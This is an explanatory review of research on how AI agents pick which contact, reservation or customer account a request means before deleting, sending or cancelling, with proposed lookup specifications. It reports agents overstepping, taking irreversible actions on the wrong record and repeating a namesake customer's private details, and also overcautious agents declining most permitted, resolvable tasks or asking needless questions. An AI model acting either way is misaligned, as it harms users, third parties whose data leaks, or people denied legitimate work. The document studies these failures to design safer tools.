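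Christoffel (2026) reports in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* that Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in September 2026. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, it is a beta that users have to choose, and they can return to "Siri Classic". In the forum answer *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer tells app developers that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects, such as deletions, and may ask which item the user means before it runs an action. *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, another answer on the forum, explains that the system decides when to confirm based on "dynamic risk evaluation" and that developers can also require confirmation. Neither answer says that Siri will ask before every message.

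In the car, Gemini repeats a dictated message and asks whether the user is ready to send it, according to Google's *Send and receive messages*. The instructions don't mention repeating the recipient's name. Google's phone instructions, *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* and *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, don't describe any confirmation step, although Gemini may still ask in practice. They focus more on helping Gemini identify the right person in the first place. Users can give Gemini access to their call logs and save relationships so that it understands "call my sister".

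The older Google Assistant had a simpler rule for calls. According to GearBrain, it called the contact immediately unless that person had several numbers or shared a first name with another contact, in which case it asked the user first. It would therefore ask if the user had both a John Marsh and a John Abara in their contacts. But if it misheard "John" as "Joan" and the user had only one Joan, with one number, it would call her without asking.

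## Finding every match: what a lookup must show the agent

An agent can ask which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant only if its search returns both. If a search for "John" returns only John Abara, the agent has no reason to ask whether the user meant John Marsh. A lookup that returns only one match is easy to write, and it works well until two records share a name.

### One request, six lookups

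Zhao and colleagues tested how much the lookup matters by keeping the request the same and changing what the search returned. They wrote 16 request templates, such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." Each agent had tools to search, open a record by its identifier, and carry out the action irreversibly. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, gave the agent only a role, such as travel assistant. When two reservations matched, the request did not show which one was meant, so an agent that cancelled either was guessing.

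The researchers ran 36 models from many vendors 80 times each per lookup. They also ran three of the newest models on selected lookups. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent took the permanent action.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First of two matches, unmarked | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
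| First of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the lookup tool returned only the first match and didn't indicate that there were others, agents acted about as often as when only one reservation existed. The tool had the same description as the one that returned every match, so an agent that trusted the description had good reason to think it had seen the whole list.

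The note made almost no difference to the earlier agents. When the researchers asked them separately how many reservations matched, most answered that there might be more, but most of those still acted in most runs. The note did stop the newest models, but it also stopped them when only one reservation matched. In that case they acted in only 4% to 13% of runs, so a user with one reservation would nearly always have to answer a needless question.

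These percentages depend on the one-sentence prompts and on templates the researchers wrote, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. The work is also a preprint, and its newest models are only three, from two companies.

### Why a count is weaker than a list

The earlier agents acted in 54% of runs when the lookup gave a count of two matches and in 20% when it listed both, although either result shows that there are two. Most of these agents could report the count correctly when asked. MiniMax M2.5 mentioned the count in its reasoning in 27 of the 30 runs where it acted despite it.

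When the lookup included the count, agents could fetch the other reservation with one more search call. Earlier agents acted in 8% of the 855 runs where they fetched it first, and in 74% of the 2,025 runs where they didn't. The agents chose whether to fetch it, so some of this difference may reflect more cautious agents. But when the same agent ran the same template, it still acted 48 percentage points less often on average in runs where it fetched the other record. The newest models fetched it every time. Claude Opus 5.5 then listed the route, date and fare of both reservations and asked which one to cancel.

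Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high also increased the share of runs in which it fetched the other record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%.

A user who sounds certain can reduce this caution. When the request also said "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", while the search still returned a count of two, the rate of acting rose from 65% to 78% among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match. GLM-4.7 changed the most. With the added sentence, it fetched the other record in 5% of runs instead of 79%, and acted in 95% instead of 9%.

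Counts worked better when they contradicted what the user said about the record the agent was about to change. In another set of tasks, a user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record showed one item. Agents that reliably deleted empty folders deleted this one in 28% of runs when the record gave a count and 29% when it listed the item. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check claims about the record they are about to change but accept claims about other records unless they can see those records. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks differ in several other ways. Whatever the reason, developers can use an item count to warn an agent that a folder isn't empty, but a count of reservations is a poor substitute for showing both of them.

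Even when shown a full list, six of the 36 earlier agents acted in more than half of their runs, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 98%. Agents did worse with longer requests. When the user first asked to cancel a reservation that matched only one record, and then asked to cancel Sophia Silva's, 29 of the 36 agents acted on the ambiguous request in at least a third of runs. In 87% of the runs where they acted on it, they acted on both matching records.

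### What a better prompt can't fix

Developers often respond to a failure like this by telling the agent to ask whenever several records match. Zhao and colleagues show mathematically why that can't work when the lookup hides the other matches from the agent.

Suppose there is one reservation for Sophia Silva in world A and two in world B. In B, every search returns only the first, and nothing else the agent is allowed to read reveals the second. The agent receives the same text in both worlds, so it has no basis for behaving differently. If it cancels without asking in 95% of runs in A, it will do the same in B.

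The formal version allows for worlds that look slightly different. Let π be the agent's policy, which covers the model, its prompt and any added checks, and let α(π) be the probability that it acts before asking its first question. The total variation distance between the worlds is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of transcripts, where a transcript is everything the agent has read and done up to the point where it acts or asks. If that distance is at most ε, then

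|α_A(π) − α_B(π)| ≤ ε.

When worlds A and B look identical to the agent, ε is zero and the agent is equally likely to act in either. If ε is 0.03, an agent that acts 95% of the time in A must act at least 92% of the time in B.

Any added check therefore has the same effect in both worlds when they look identical to the agent. If a new line in the prompt cuts how often the agent acts from 95% to 20% in B, it does the same in A. A second model that reviews the agent's action also has the same effect in both worlds if it reads only what the agent has read. The agent can treat the two worlds differently before asking only if it is given a new lookup whose results differ between them.

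Suppose one request in 100 uses a name that several resources share. If the lookup returns every match, the agent can ask the user about that request alone. An agent that sees only one match per lookup can't tell which request is ambiguous, so it has to ask about all 100 to catch it.

The experiment fits this. The researchers added a prompt line telling agents to act only within what the user's words authorize, and to ask when several records fit. When the search returned a first match without showing whether there were others, each agent given the line acted at nearly the same rate whether one record fit or two, with a difference of at most 9 percentage points. When the search gave a count, the line did help, cutting the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But it also made many of them reluctant to act. With the line, 16 of the 36 acted on at most a quarter of requests where the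 search listed a single match, and only seven used the line selectively.

The bound applies only until the agent asks its first question, because the user's answer can show which world the agent is in. It also assumes that the details of the returned record offer no clue about this, but in practice a reservation for last Tuesday might make an agent suspicious.

### Two customers with the same name

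*τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark that tests agents on customer service for a simulated shop and airline, has the same weakness. The shop's policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to authenticate each customer by email address, or by name and zip code. If two customers share a name and zip code, the lookup returns the first one in the database. No two of the 500 customers in the published data share both, so the problem never arises in the benchmark.

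Zhao and colleagues added a namesake for the customer in each of 87 tasks. The namesake had the same name, city and zip code, but a different street, email address, payment methods and orders. Thirteen earlier agents handled the tasks, with DeepSeek V3.2 playing the customer. The researchers compared four lookups. The released lookup returned the first match, and the complete lookup returned every match. The masked lookup returned every match with part of each street address hidden. The street check returned an account only after the customer gave a matching street.

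The results below are for customers who knew their street and gave it if the agent asked. The researchers counted a leak when an agent's message to the customer repeated something from the namesake's profile or orders, such as an email address or order number. They counted mentions of the namesake's street name separately. Unless a row specifies whether the namesake came before or after the real customer in the database, its figures average both kinds of run.

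| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the namesake's data | Named the namesake's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| Released, namesake first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Released, both orders | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Complete | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

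When the released lookup returned the namesake, agents nearly always treated the account as the customer's own. In one conversation, an agent told a customer called Yara that it had found her account, then cancelled an order in a different Yara's account. Few tasks succeeded because the namesake's account held none of the orders the customer was asking about, but agents sometimes changed something else in it. When the real customer came first in the database, the same lookup caused no wrong changes and no leaks.

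The agents were following the shop's rules, which treat a name and zip code as proof of identity. Under these rules, agents use one lookup to determine both which account the customer means and whether the customer may use it, so a wrong match passes both checks.

Warnings and prompts also did little here. The researchers hadn't given the original customers a street to supply on request. With these customers and the namesake first, agents made 211 wrong changes in 1,131 conversations without having questioned the account. The total was 178 with a note that others might match, 189 with the prompt line, 216 with the limit stated in the tool's description, and 19 with the complete lookup. Extra reasoning also had little information to work with. With the released lookup, gpt-oss-120b made 19 such changes in 87 conversations at low effort and 15 at high effort.

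Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always fetched another record when a count indicated that one existed, but the released lookup didn't give them a count. With that lookup, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account 11 times in 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 7 times in 40. Neither model changed the wrong account in 40 conversations with the complete lookup, though that result is consistent with a true error rate as high as 7%.

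Asking didn't always help either. With the original customers, agents using the complete lookup changed the wrong account 86 times, and in 67 of those they had already questioned whether it was the right one. In 36 of the 67, the simulated customer had confirmed the agent's choice. The simulated customer didn't know its email address and often picked one the agent had offered. Asking protects the namesake only if the customer knows something that distinguishes the two accounts.

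The researchers also tried adding a rule that a name and zip code don't identify a customer when the lookup returns a warning that others may match. With both the rule and the note, the two newest models no longer changed wrong accounts, but only because they stopped changing accounts at all. In tasks where the customer had no namesake and knew their street, but the lookup still returned its warning, the rule and the note together cut the number of tasks these models completed from 67 of 80 to 2.

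The collisions are artificial and all the customer data is synthetic, so the experiment shows what happens when two customers share a name and zip code, but not how often that occurs in a real shop. The 87 tasks involve only 38 customers, and each agent had one conversation per task.

### The privacy cost of listing candidates

The complete lookup reduced wrong changes but led agents to leak account details. To tell the accounts apart, agents mostly opened both profiles, and then repeated details from the wrong one to the customer. With the original customers, 39% of the tasks agents completed with this lookup included a leak. A benchmark that scores only completion would count these tasks as successes.

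After the addresses were masked, agents still leaked information through their questions. The lookup hid most of the house number but left the street name, so an agent saw, for example, "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street". Agents read out both options and asked the customer which was right. The customer learned that somebody with the same name lived on the other street, which in a small zip code may be enough to find that person.

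The street check avoided this by comparing addresses on the shop's server. When two customers matched, the lookup returned an error requiring a street address. The agent asked for one, the customer gave it, and the server returned only the matching account. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% with no namesake, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 5 points. No agent's completion rate was more than 6 points below its rate without a namesake.

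The zeros for wrong changes and leaks are less surprising, because a lookup that returns only the account with the right street can't expose the other one, as long as the customer tells the truth. The street check also makes two changes at once. The agent learns what to ask for, and the lookup withholds the candidates. The researchers didn't test a complete lookup with an instruction to ask for the street, so it isn't clear how much each change contributes. They also didn't test customers who lie about their street or don't know it.

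Dishonest callers are a serious problem for this design. An ex-partner, a neighbour or anyone who has seen an envelope may know a person's name, zip code and street. Giving the street shows which account the caller means, but not that the caller has any right to it. A shop therefore needs to authenticate callers separately, as Zhao and colleagues point out. If customers log in first, the shop already has their account identifiers and doesn't need to look them up by name. The error message also reveals a little, because it tells anyone who tries a name and zip code that two customers share them.

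None of this applies to the three Johns, because they are all in the user's own address book and listing them reveals nothing new. A lookup can return a full list of resources the user is already allowed to see, but records that belong to other people are better checked on the server.

### How often deployed tools hide matches

To find out whether real tools have this flaw, Zhao and colleagues surveyed the source code of 418 lookup tools from agent toolkits, five benchmarks and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Many of the tools limited how many results they returned. Among the tools with a limit in toolkits and MCP servers, 85 (40%) did not indicate when there were more results, and neither did any of the 82 in benchmarks.

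In 73 of the 85 cases, the service behind the tool reported whether there were more results, but the tool discarded that information. For example, one tool for Stripe, a payments company, lists customers but drops the field that shows whether the list continues.

These figures overstate the risk from deployed tools when only a few records share a name. Of the 85 tools, 79 returned at least ten records, so a search for John in an address book with three Johns would list them all. Only four of the 418 clearly returned a single match when several could fit. Three of those were in benchmarks, and the fourth looked up places on Google Maps. A limit of ten matters more for requests like "clean up old branches", where an agent might see the first ten of 60 branches and assume there are no others.

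The survey is a rough guide, because the researchers chose the software by hand and had a language model classify the tools. One researcher checked 20 of the tools and agreed with the model on 18.

The July 2026 version of MCP, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), has no standard way to mark a tool's results as partial. GenMCP, a software library generated from the official schema, lists only five fields for a tool result: the content, a structured version of it, an error flag, a result type and metadata. An ordinary response has the result type "complete", which appears to mean only that the call needs no more input, but a model could take it to mean that the list is complete. MCP has a marker for further pages, but Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) limits it to four operations that list what a server offers, such as its tools and prompts.

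A marker also helps only if the agent follows it up. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from a program that passes data from services such as code hosts and project trackers to coding agents. When a response was too long and the program sent only the first part, no agent ever requested the next. They could check this only in their own program's logs. The newest models always fetched the second reservation in Zhao and colleagues' test, but there the first page held a single record and the count showed exactly one more. The first part of a long search result, by contrast, may contain enough for the agent to continue its task.

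Petrova and colleagues also found that the order of results mattered little. They showed five models lists of candidate files and asked which file in each list needed changing. Putting the right file first in about 70% of lists instead of 50% changed accuracy by less than 3 points for every model. A developer with limited space should therefore care more about including every plausible candidate than about ranking them.

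A lookup can return everything it finds and still miss the intended target. In 221 of 500 programming tasks, Petrova and colleagues' keyword search, which imitates how coding agents look for files, never returned the right file. In one of these tasks, the file's path shared no words with the problem description. Contact searches can fail in the same way. A search for "John" that skips "Jonathan Marsh" and "J. Marsh" might return one John and accurately report one match.

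The program that runs the model can also lose matches after the lookup has returned them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that saves space by summarizing tool results before the model sees them. For a search, the model sees a line such as "Search completed (23 matches found)" instead of the list of matches. A count did much less than a list to stop the earlier agents.

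### A specification for lookups before irreversible actions

The evidence supports seven requirements for a lookup whose result an agent may use to delete, send or cancel something. Requirements 3 and 5 extend the findings to cases nobody has tested in this form.

1. Return every match if the user may see them all, with details that tell them apart. For John, these could include his full name, organisation and email address, and the date of his last message.
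2. Include the total number of matches and state whether the list is complete, even if there is only one. Without this, a single match looks the same as the first of many.
3. If there are too many matches to return, ask for a narrower description and withhold the identifiers until the list fits. An agent is much less likely to act on a record when it doesn't have the identifier.
4. Put any limit in the result itself. A limit that appeared only in the tool's description left even the newest models acting in 38% to 81% of runs.
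5. State where the lookup searched and whether it matched the exact words or something close to them. This would help with a request like "cancel my job", where the agent chose the job with the most similar name.
6. If the candidates are other people's records, authenticate the user first. Then ask for a detail that separates the candidates, compare it on the server and limit the number of attempts, so that nobody can find the right street by guessing.
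7. Pass the result to the model without shortening it to a count or cutting it off.

A developer can build most of this with existing tools. *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, labels every response with the page number, the page count and a marker for further pages, so that any truncation is visible. An MCP server can put a total and a completeness field in the structured part of its result and declare both in advance. The protocol also lets a server request more input and specify what to ask the user, which suits a street check.

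The third requirement will sometimes be a nuisance, because someone who wants to message all 40 members of a club shouldn't have to narrow the list until it fits on a page. For a request that covers a whole group, the lookup could instead return the full list in pages and block the agent from acting until it has read the last page.

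## Deciding whether to act, look further or ask

An agent that has found every candidate, such as all three Johns, may still not know which one the user meant. It can choose one and act, look for more evidence, or ask the user. Asking every time would prevent many mistakes, but few people would keep using an assistant that questioned every message. Researchers have proposed several rules for making this choice, and they can lead to different decisions in the same case.

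Suppose a user asks an agent to send something to John. The user wrote to John Marsh that morning, so the agent estimates a 95% chance that the user means Marsh, a 4% chance that they mean John Abara and a 1% chance that they mean John Teller. These numbers are invented. In one version of the request, the item is a lunch invitation, and in the other it is a file listing everyone's salary.

### A minimum score and a clear lead

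Babu and Indukuri propose a gate that an agent has to pass after it chooses a tool and before it uses it. Each tool has a list of the kinds of resource it needs. An email tool must have a recipient, for example, and may also have a thread and an attachment. For each reference in the request, the agent collects the plausible candidates, scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it fits, and records its evidence. It treats the reference as resolved only if

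s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ,

where s₁ is the best candidate's score, s₂ is the second best, τ is a minimum score and δ is a minimum lead. If any required reference fails, the agent asks the user instead of acting.

With τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.3, Marsh passes easily, and the agent sends the message. If the user had written to both Marsh and Abara that morning, the scores might be 0.55 and 0.44, and the agent would ask.

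The minimum lead matters most when the agent scores each candidate separately. It might give Marsh 0.92 and Abara 0.88, both above the minimum score, although it has almost no reason to prefer Marsh. If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, a best score above 0.8 guarantees a lead of more than 0.6, so a minimum lead δ of 0.3 has no effect.

The gate gives the same result for the lunch invitation and the salary file, because neither condition accounts for the harm a mistake would cause. A developer could set a higher minimum for riskier tools, but both messages use the same email tool. The gate can also only compare the candidates the lookup returns.

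### Weighing an error against a question

Another approach compares the expected harm of acting with the cost of asking. Let q be the chance that the agent's best candidate is wrong, H the harm of acting on the wrong target, and C the cost of a question. Acting has an expected cost of qH. Asking costs C, assuming that the user's answer always settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

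qH > C, or equivalently q > C/H.

The break-even probability of error is C/H. Suppose a question takes 20p of the user's time and attention, inviting the wrong John causes £2 of embarrassment, and sending a salary file to the wrong person causes £10,000 of harm.

| | Lunch invitation | Salary file |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong target | £2 | £10,000 |
| Cost of a question | 20p | 20p |
| Break-even chance of error | 10% | 0.002% |
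| Expected harm at a 5% chance of error | 10p | £500 |
| Decision | Send | Ask |

The agent is equally sure which John is meant in both cases, but it should send the invitation and ask before sharing the salary file. When it weighs the possible harm, it has to include harm to other people, because most of the damage from a leaked salary file falls on colleagues who never gave the agent any instructions.

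The same comparison applies to looking further. Searching the user's calendar takes a second and requires no effort from the user, so it is usually worth doing before asking. If the calendar lists "Lunch, John A." for that day, the agent's 95% estimate for Marsh was badly wrong.

The weak point is the estimate of q. To send the salary file without asking, the agent would have to be more than 99.998% sure, and a language model's stated confidence probably can't distinguish 99.998% from 99.9%. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that agents tend to be overconfident. When the potential harm is this large, weighing the harms of each option will in practice mean asking nearly every time.

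### Seen, answered or disclosed

Zhao and colleagues don't use a probability at all. Under their look-or-ask standard, an agent first identifies the claims that a request takes for granted, such as that exactly one John fits. Before the user loses the chance to object, each claim has to meet one of three conditions:

1. The agent has seen that it holds. For example, a search that lists every match returned one John.
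2. The agent asked the user about it as an open question, and the user either answered or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
3. The agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

In the example, the search returned three Johns, so the name alone doesn't identify one. The agent should ask which John the user means before it sends the salary file. It should also ask before it sends the lunch invitation, unless it can withdraw the invitation afterward. If it can, it could invite one John and tell the user, "I've invited John Marsh. You also have a John Abara and a John Teller in your contacts." It could treat the salary file the same way only if the mail program delayed the email long enough for the user to read the agent's note and stop the email.

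The standard does not specify how much context is enough to settle a reference. If the user had mentioned John Marsh by his full name a moment earlier, most people would know who "John" was. An email from that morning is weaker evidence, and deciding whether it is enough seems to require judging probability after all. Zhao and colleagues' tasks avoid this difficulty because the competing records fit the request equally well.

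Agents also don't use the third condition reliably. When the researchers told 13 earlier agents that they could undo an action and gave them a tool to do so, those that had held back became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted when the lookup gave a count of two matches, but 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted, so the user may not know there is something to undo.

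### Should the cost of a question count?

Zhao and colleagues' standard requires an agent to look or ask no matter how unlikely a collision is. Other policies instead weigh the value of an answer against the burden of asking, an idea that goes back at least to Howard's 1966 work on information value.

The two approaches differ most clearly when a lookup returns one John but may have missed others. If one name in 100 belongs to two contacts, and the agent has an even chance of seeing the wrong one, the chance of error is 0.5%. The expected harm is then 1p for the lunch invitation and £50 for the salary file. Based on those figures, the agent should send the invitation but ask about the file. Under the look-or-ask standard, it should ask in both cases, because it hasn't confirmed that there is only one John.

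As a legal precedent, Zhao and colleagues cite the Restatement (Second) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of American law on people who act for others, such as brokers. According to a comment on section 44, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. By the same rule, an AI agent may have permission to email all three Johns but lack the authority to email any of them until it knows which one the user meant.

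The precedent supports asking when the agent can see three Johns. It less clearly supports asking when the agent has seen one John and no sign of others, because the comment depends on what the agent should realize. The word "ordinarily" also leaves room for exceptions, and the comment concerns human agents, who rarely get hundreds of small instructions a day.

The best argument for always checking is that an agent's estimates are least reliable when they matter most. An agent that sees only one record will be confident whether or not there is a second. But questions use up the user's attention, which is the best argument for weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking. A user who has to answer 20 questions about lunch invitations may answer the one about the salary file without reading it.

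In practice, both approaches would have the agent ask about the salary file, and both let it make a harmless change that it reports and can undo. They differ only over actions that can't be undone but would do little harm if wrong. For those, weighing the potential harm seems more sensible, provided the developer sets the level of harm in advance rather than leaving the agent to estimate it during a task. The agent should always check before serious, irreversible actions.

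### What the gate achieved

Babu and Indukuri tested their gate on 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They ran each task with every combination of five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, two Claude models and Llama 3.3 70B) and six methods, which made 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

In the simplest method, the agent received the request and all the tools and had to act. A second method limited the tools to those related to the request, and a third to those needed for the next step. A fourth retrieved candidates for the agent to choose from. The last two used the gate, which let the agent defer by asking the user or declining to act. One of these used only the gate, while the other also filtered the tools and required the agent to record evidence for its choice of target.

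| Method | Correct action | Wrong target | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Related tools only | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools for the next step only | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Candidates retrieved | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with tool filter and evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

The gate eliminated wrong-target actions but also cut correct actions by more than half. Retrieving candidates made no difference on its own, which suggests that these agents needed the option to stop more than a better list of candidates. The extra evidence requirement only reduced the number of completed tasks, since the gate had already eliminated the errors.

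The comparison is unfair to the methods without a gate, because the researchers instructed those agents to act. An agent that always deferred would also have a wrong-target rate of zero. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that a different prompt or a rule about asking might have made the other methods safer. The experiment therefore shows the effect of letting agents defer, but not that the gate works better than telling an agent to ask when it is unsure.

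The errors were also concentrated in a few tasks. The published percentages imply that 40 of the direct method's 78 errors came from eight calendar tasks, in which it chose the wrong event every time. Models typically chose an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event itself. When five models all make the same mistake, the tasks may share a misleading feature, or the intended answer may be debatable. Another 25 errors came from five tasks where the environment contained nothing to show which target the user meant, so an agent that had to act could not succeed. The remaining 13 came from name collisions and from projects that appeared in several systems. The direct method made no errors on document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicate records.

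Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked unnecessarily, but they counted only tasks that they had labelled unambiguous. In the other tasks, such as those with two people called Alex, the agent could often have worked out the target from the available information. The gate led to a correct action in 95 of its 300 runs and deferred in the other 205. Only 25 of those deferrals were on the five tasks that nobody could resolve without the user. The other 180, or 60% of all runs, were on tasks where the environment contained enough information to identify a unique target. The stricter version of the gate made 197 such deferrals, or 66% of runs.

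Some of those deferrals were probably wise, since the direct method failed on every calendar task of the kind described above. But the direct method acted correctly in 222 runs, so the gate prevented 78 wrong actions but also 127 correct ones.

The gate prevented 78 errors but led to 205 deferrals. If each deferral means asking the user one question, and the answer always identifies the target, the gate is worthwhile when a wrong target does more than about 2.6 times (205/78) as much harm as a question. Sending a salary file to the wrong person easily does that much harm. But runs ended as soon as the agent deferred, so the experiment doesn't show whether users could have answered or whether the agent would then have chosen correctly.

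The experiment also can't help a developer choose τ and δ, because the researchers implemented the gate by prompting the models to compare candidates, not by using calibrated scores. They designed most of the tasks to be confusing, so the gate might defer much less often in ordinary work.

### When models ask

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests whether models ask at the right time. A shopper refers to an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the model has to work out which item it is. It can ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price or position. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. A wrong answer is 2 points worse than a correct one, so asking one question that removes the doubt breaks even when the chance of error is 0.1/2, or 5%.

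The untrained model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its average score was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for a version that never asked. Many of its questions were offers, such as to add something to the shopping cart, rather than attempts to identify the item. The prompt hadn't told the model to identify the item or that it could ask, so this result reflects its default behavior more than its ability.

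Training raised the average score to about 0.94. The most successful method used one model to write questions and answers and trained a separate component to choose between them. That component learned to ask while more than one candidate remained, and did so in over 99% of its decisions. With two equally likely jackets, the chance of error is 50%, ten times the break-even level, so weighing the risk of error against the burden of asking leads to the same behaviour as always checking. The task was easier than real work, though. The researchers gave the model the list of candidates, and unambiguous cases listed only one item, revealing that no question was needed. The simulated shopper also always answered truthfully.

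Matsnev's method has the agent report its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, and ask the user a question when that uncertainty passes a threshold. A single confidence score doesn't show why an agent is unsure. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because there are many similar shirts to compare or because the user hasn't given a size, and only the missing size calls for a question.

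One study tested five models on tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. It measured F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were needed with the share of needed questions that the agent asked. In simulated household tasks, F1 was 73% higher on average with the study's method than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a method that also kept earlier scores in the agent's memory. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often the agents still made mistakes.

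*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests whether agents consistently make the right choice. It simulates a car's voice assistant with 58 tools and 19 policies. *TRACE* (2026) explains that some of the tasks are deliberately ambiguous, and that the agent should resolve the ambiguity from available information if it can and ask the driver only if it can't. An agent can therefore fail by asking too soon or by guessing. According to Zhao and colleagues, leading models solve fewer than half of these tasks consistently because they act too early.

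One entry in a competition based on the benchmark shows that an agent's choice can vary between runs of the same task. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) added checks to Claude Opus 4.8 and ran each task three times. The agent solved eight of the ten ambiguous tasks at least once but only four of them all three times. Of ten ordinary tasks, it solved six at least once and five all three times. An agent that asks about an ambiguous name in one run and guesses in the next is hard to rely on, though ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

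More questions don't necessarily help either. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a second model to *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark, to ask questions on the agent's behalf. They gave the agent vague instructions and rewarded the second model according to how much each exchange helped it predict the customer's real goal:

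R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L.

G is the goal, x is the conversation so far, Q and A are the question and answer, and L is the length of the goal in tokens, the units of text that a model reads. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing and negative if the exchange makes the goal harder to predict, so a pointless question scores zero or less.

Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model, which asked 2.6, success fell slightly to 23.0%. When the researchers instead trained a model to ask questions that another model judged to be good, average success for one agent fell from 15.4% to 13.2%.

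The gain is modest, and the airline half of the test had only 50 tasks, so a single task changed the airline score by 2 points. With the DeepSeek-V3.2 agent, the untrained model scored 39.6% and the trained one 39.7%, though the untrained model asked nearly four times as many questions. Most failures also had other causes. One agent succeeded in only 18% of tasks even when the researchers gave it the customer's full instructions, so asking questions could not have helped it much.

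People sometimes act on a guess and check it afterwards. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in Minecraft. The builders often asked about task details, such as the colour or direction of some blocks, but asked no questions aimed at the ambiguous references to objects, such as "the red end" of a row. They usually guessed, placed the blocks and then asked something like "like that?" Llama 3.3 70B, the model that asked most, produced five relevant questions about those references.

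Guessing sometimes wasted effort. One builder misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to redo much of the work, whereas a model given the same instruction asked whether to mirror the blocks. The comparison favours the models, though, because their prompt told them to ask a question if an instruction might be ambiguous. The counts are also small, and one person judged which questions were relevant.

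The builders' habit of acting first and then asking "like that?" makes sense in Minecraft, where the other person can see each block and a mistake is easy to remove. The look-or-ask standard permits this because the builders disclosed each action while they could still undo it. An agent can safely do the same when it moves a paragraph in a draft, but not when it emails a salary file. It also has to ask afterwards, which most of the agents in Zhao and colleagues' test with reversible actions often failed to do.

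### Asking a question that helps

When a user mentions "Alex" and the agent finds two people with that name, Babu and Indukuri suggest asking whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. The user may not have known there were two, and this question includes the detail that distinguishes them. Asking only "Which Alex do you mean?" leaves the user to work out why the agent is confused.

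A question is more informative when its possible answers rule out more candidates. Suppose four launch documents are equally likely. All are PDFs, Priya wrote two, and each has a different date. Asking whether the user wants the PDF rules out nothing, asking whether Priya wrote it leaves two, and asking for the date leaves one. Khebour and Krishnaswamy used the same principle to calculate how many questions each case needed, by repeatedly choosing the feature that best divided the remaining candidates.

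But asking for the date helps only if the user remembers it. If they remember the author instead, two questions they can answer are better than one about the date. The wording of a question can also make it hard to answer. In an example from Madge and colleagues, the instruction was to build on "the red end", and the model's question was whether that meant the block at [3, 0, 1] or the one at [0, 0, 1]. The coordinates identify each end exactly, but a person looking at the structure would find it easier to choose between the left end and the right. Agents that work with files and databases can make the same mistake by offering the user two long volume IDs.

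The cost comparison can take unhelpful answers into account. Let r be the chance that the agent still has the wrong target after the user replies. Asking now costs C + rH, so it is worthwhile only when

(q − r)H > C.

If two customers share a name and the caller knows nothing that distinguishes their accounts, an agent has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one whether or not it asks, so the question is useless however much harm a mistake would do. In Zhao and colleagues' retail test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong account 14 times after questioning whether it was the right one. None of those changes followed an answer that identified the correct account, and ten followed an answer that couldn't have identified it. An agent in that position needs to find another way to distinguish the accounts, or leave both unchanged and pass the request to a person.

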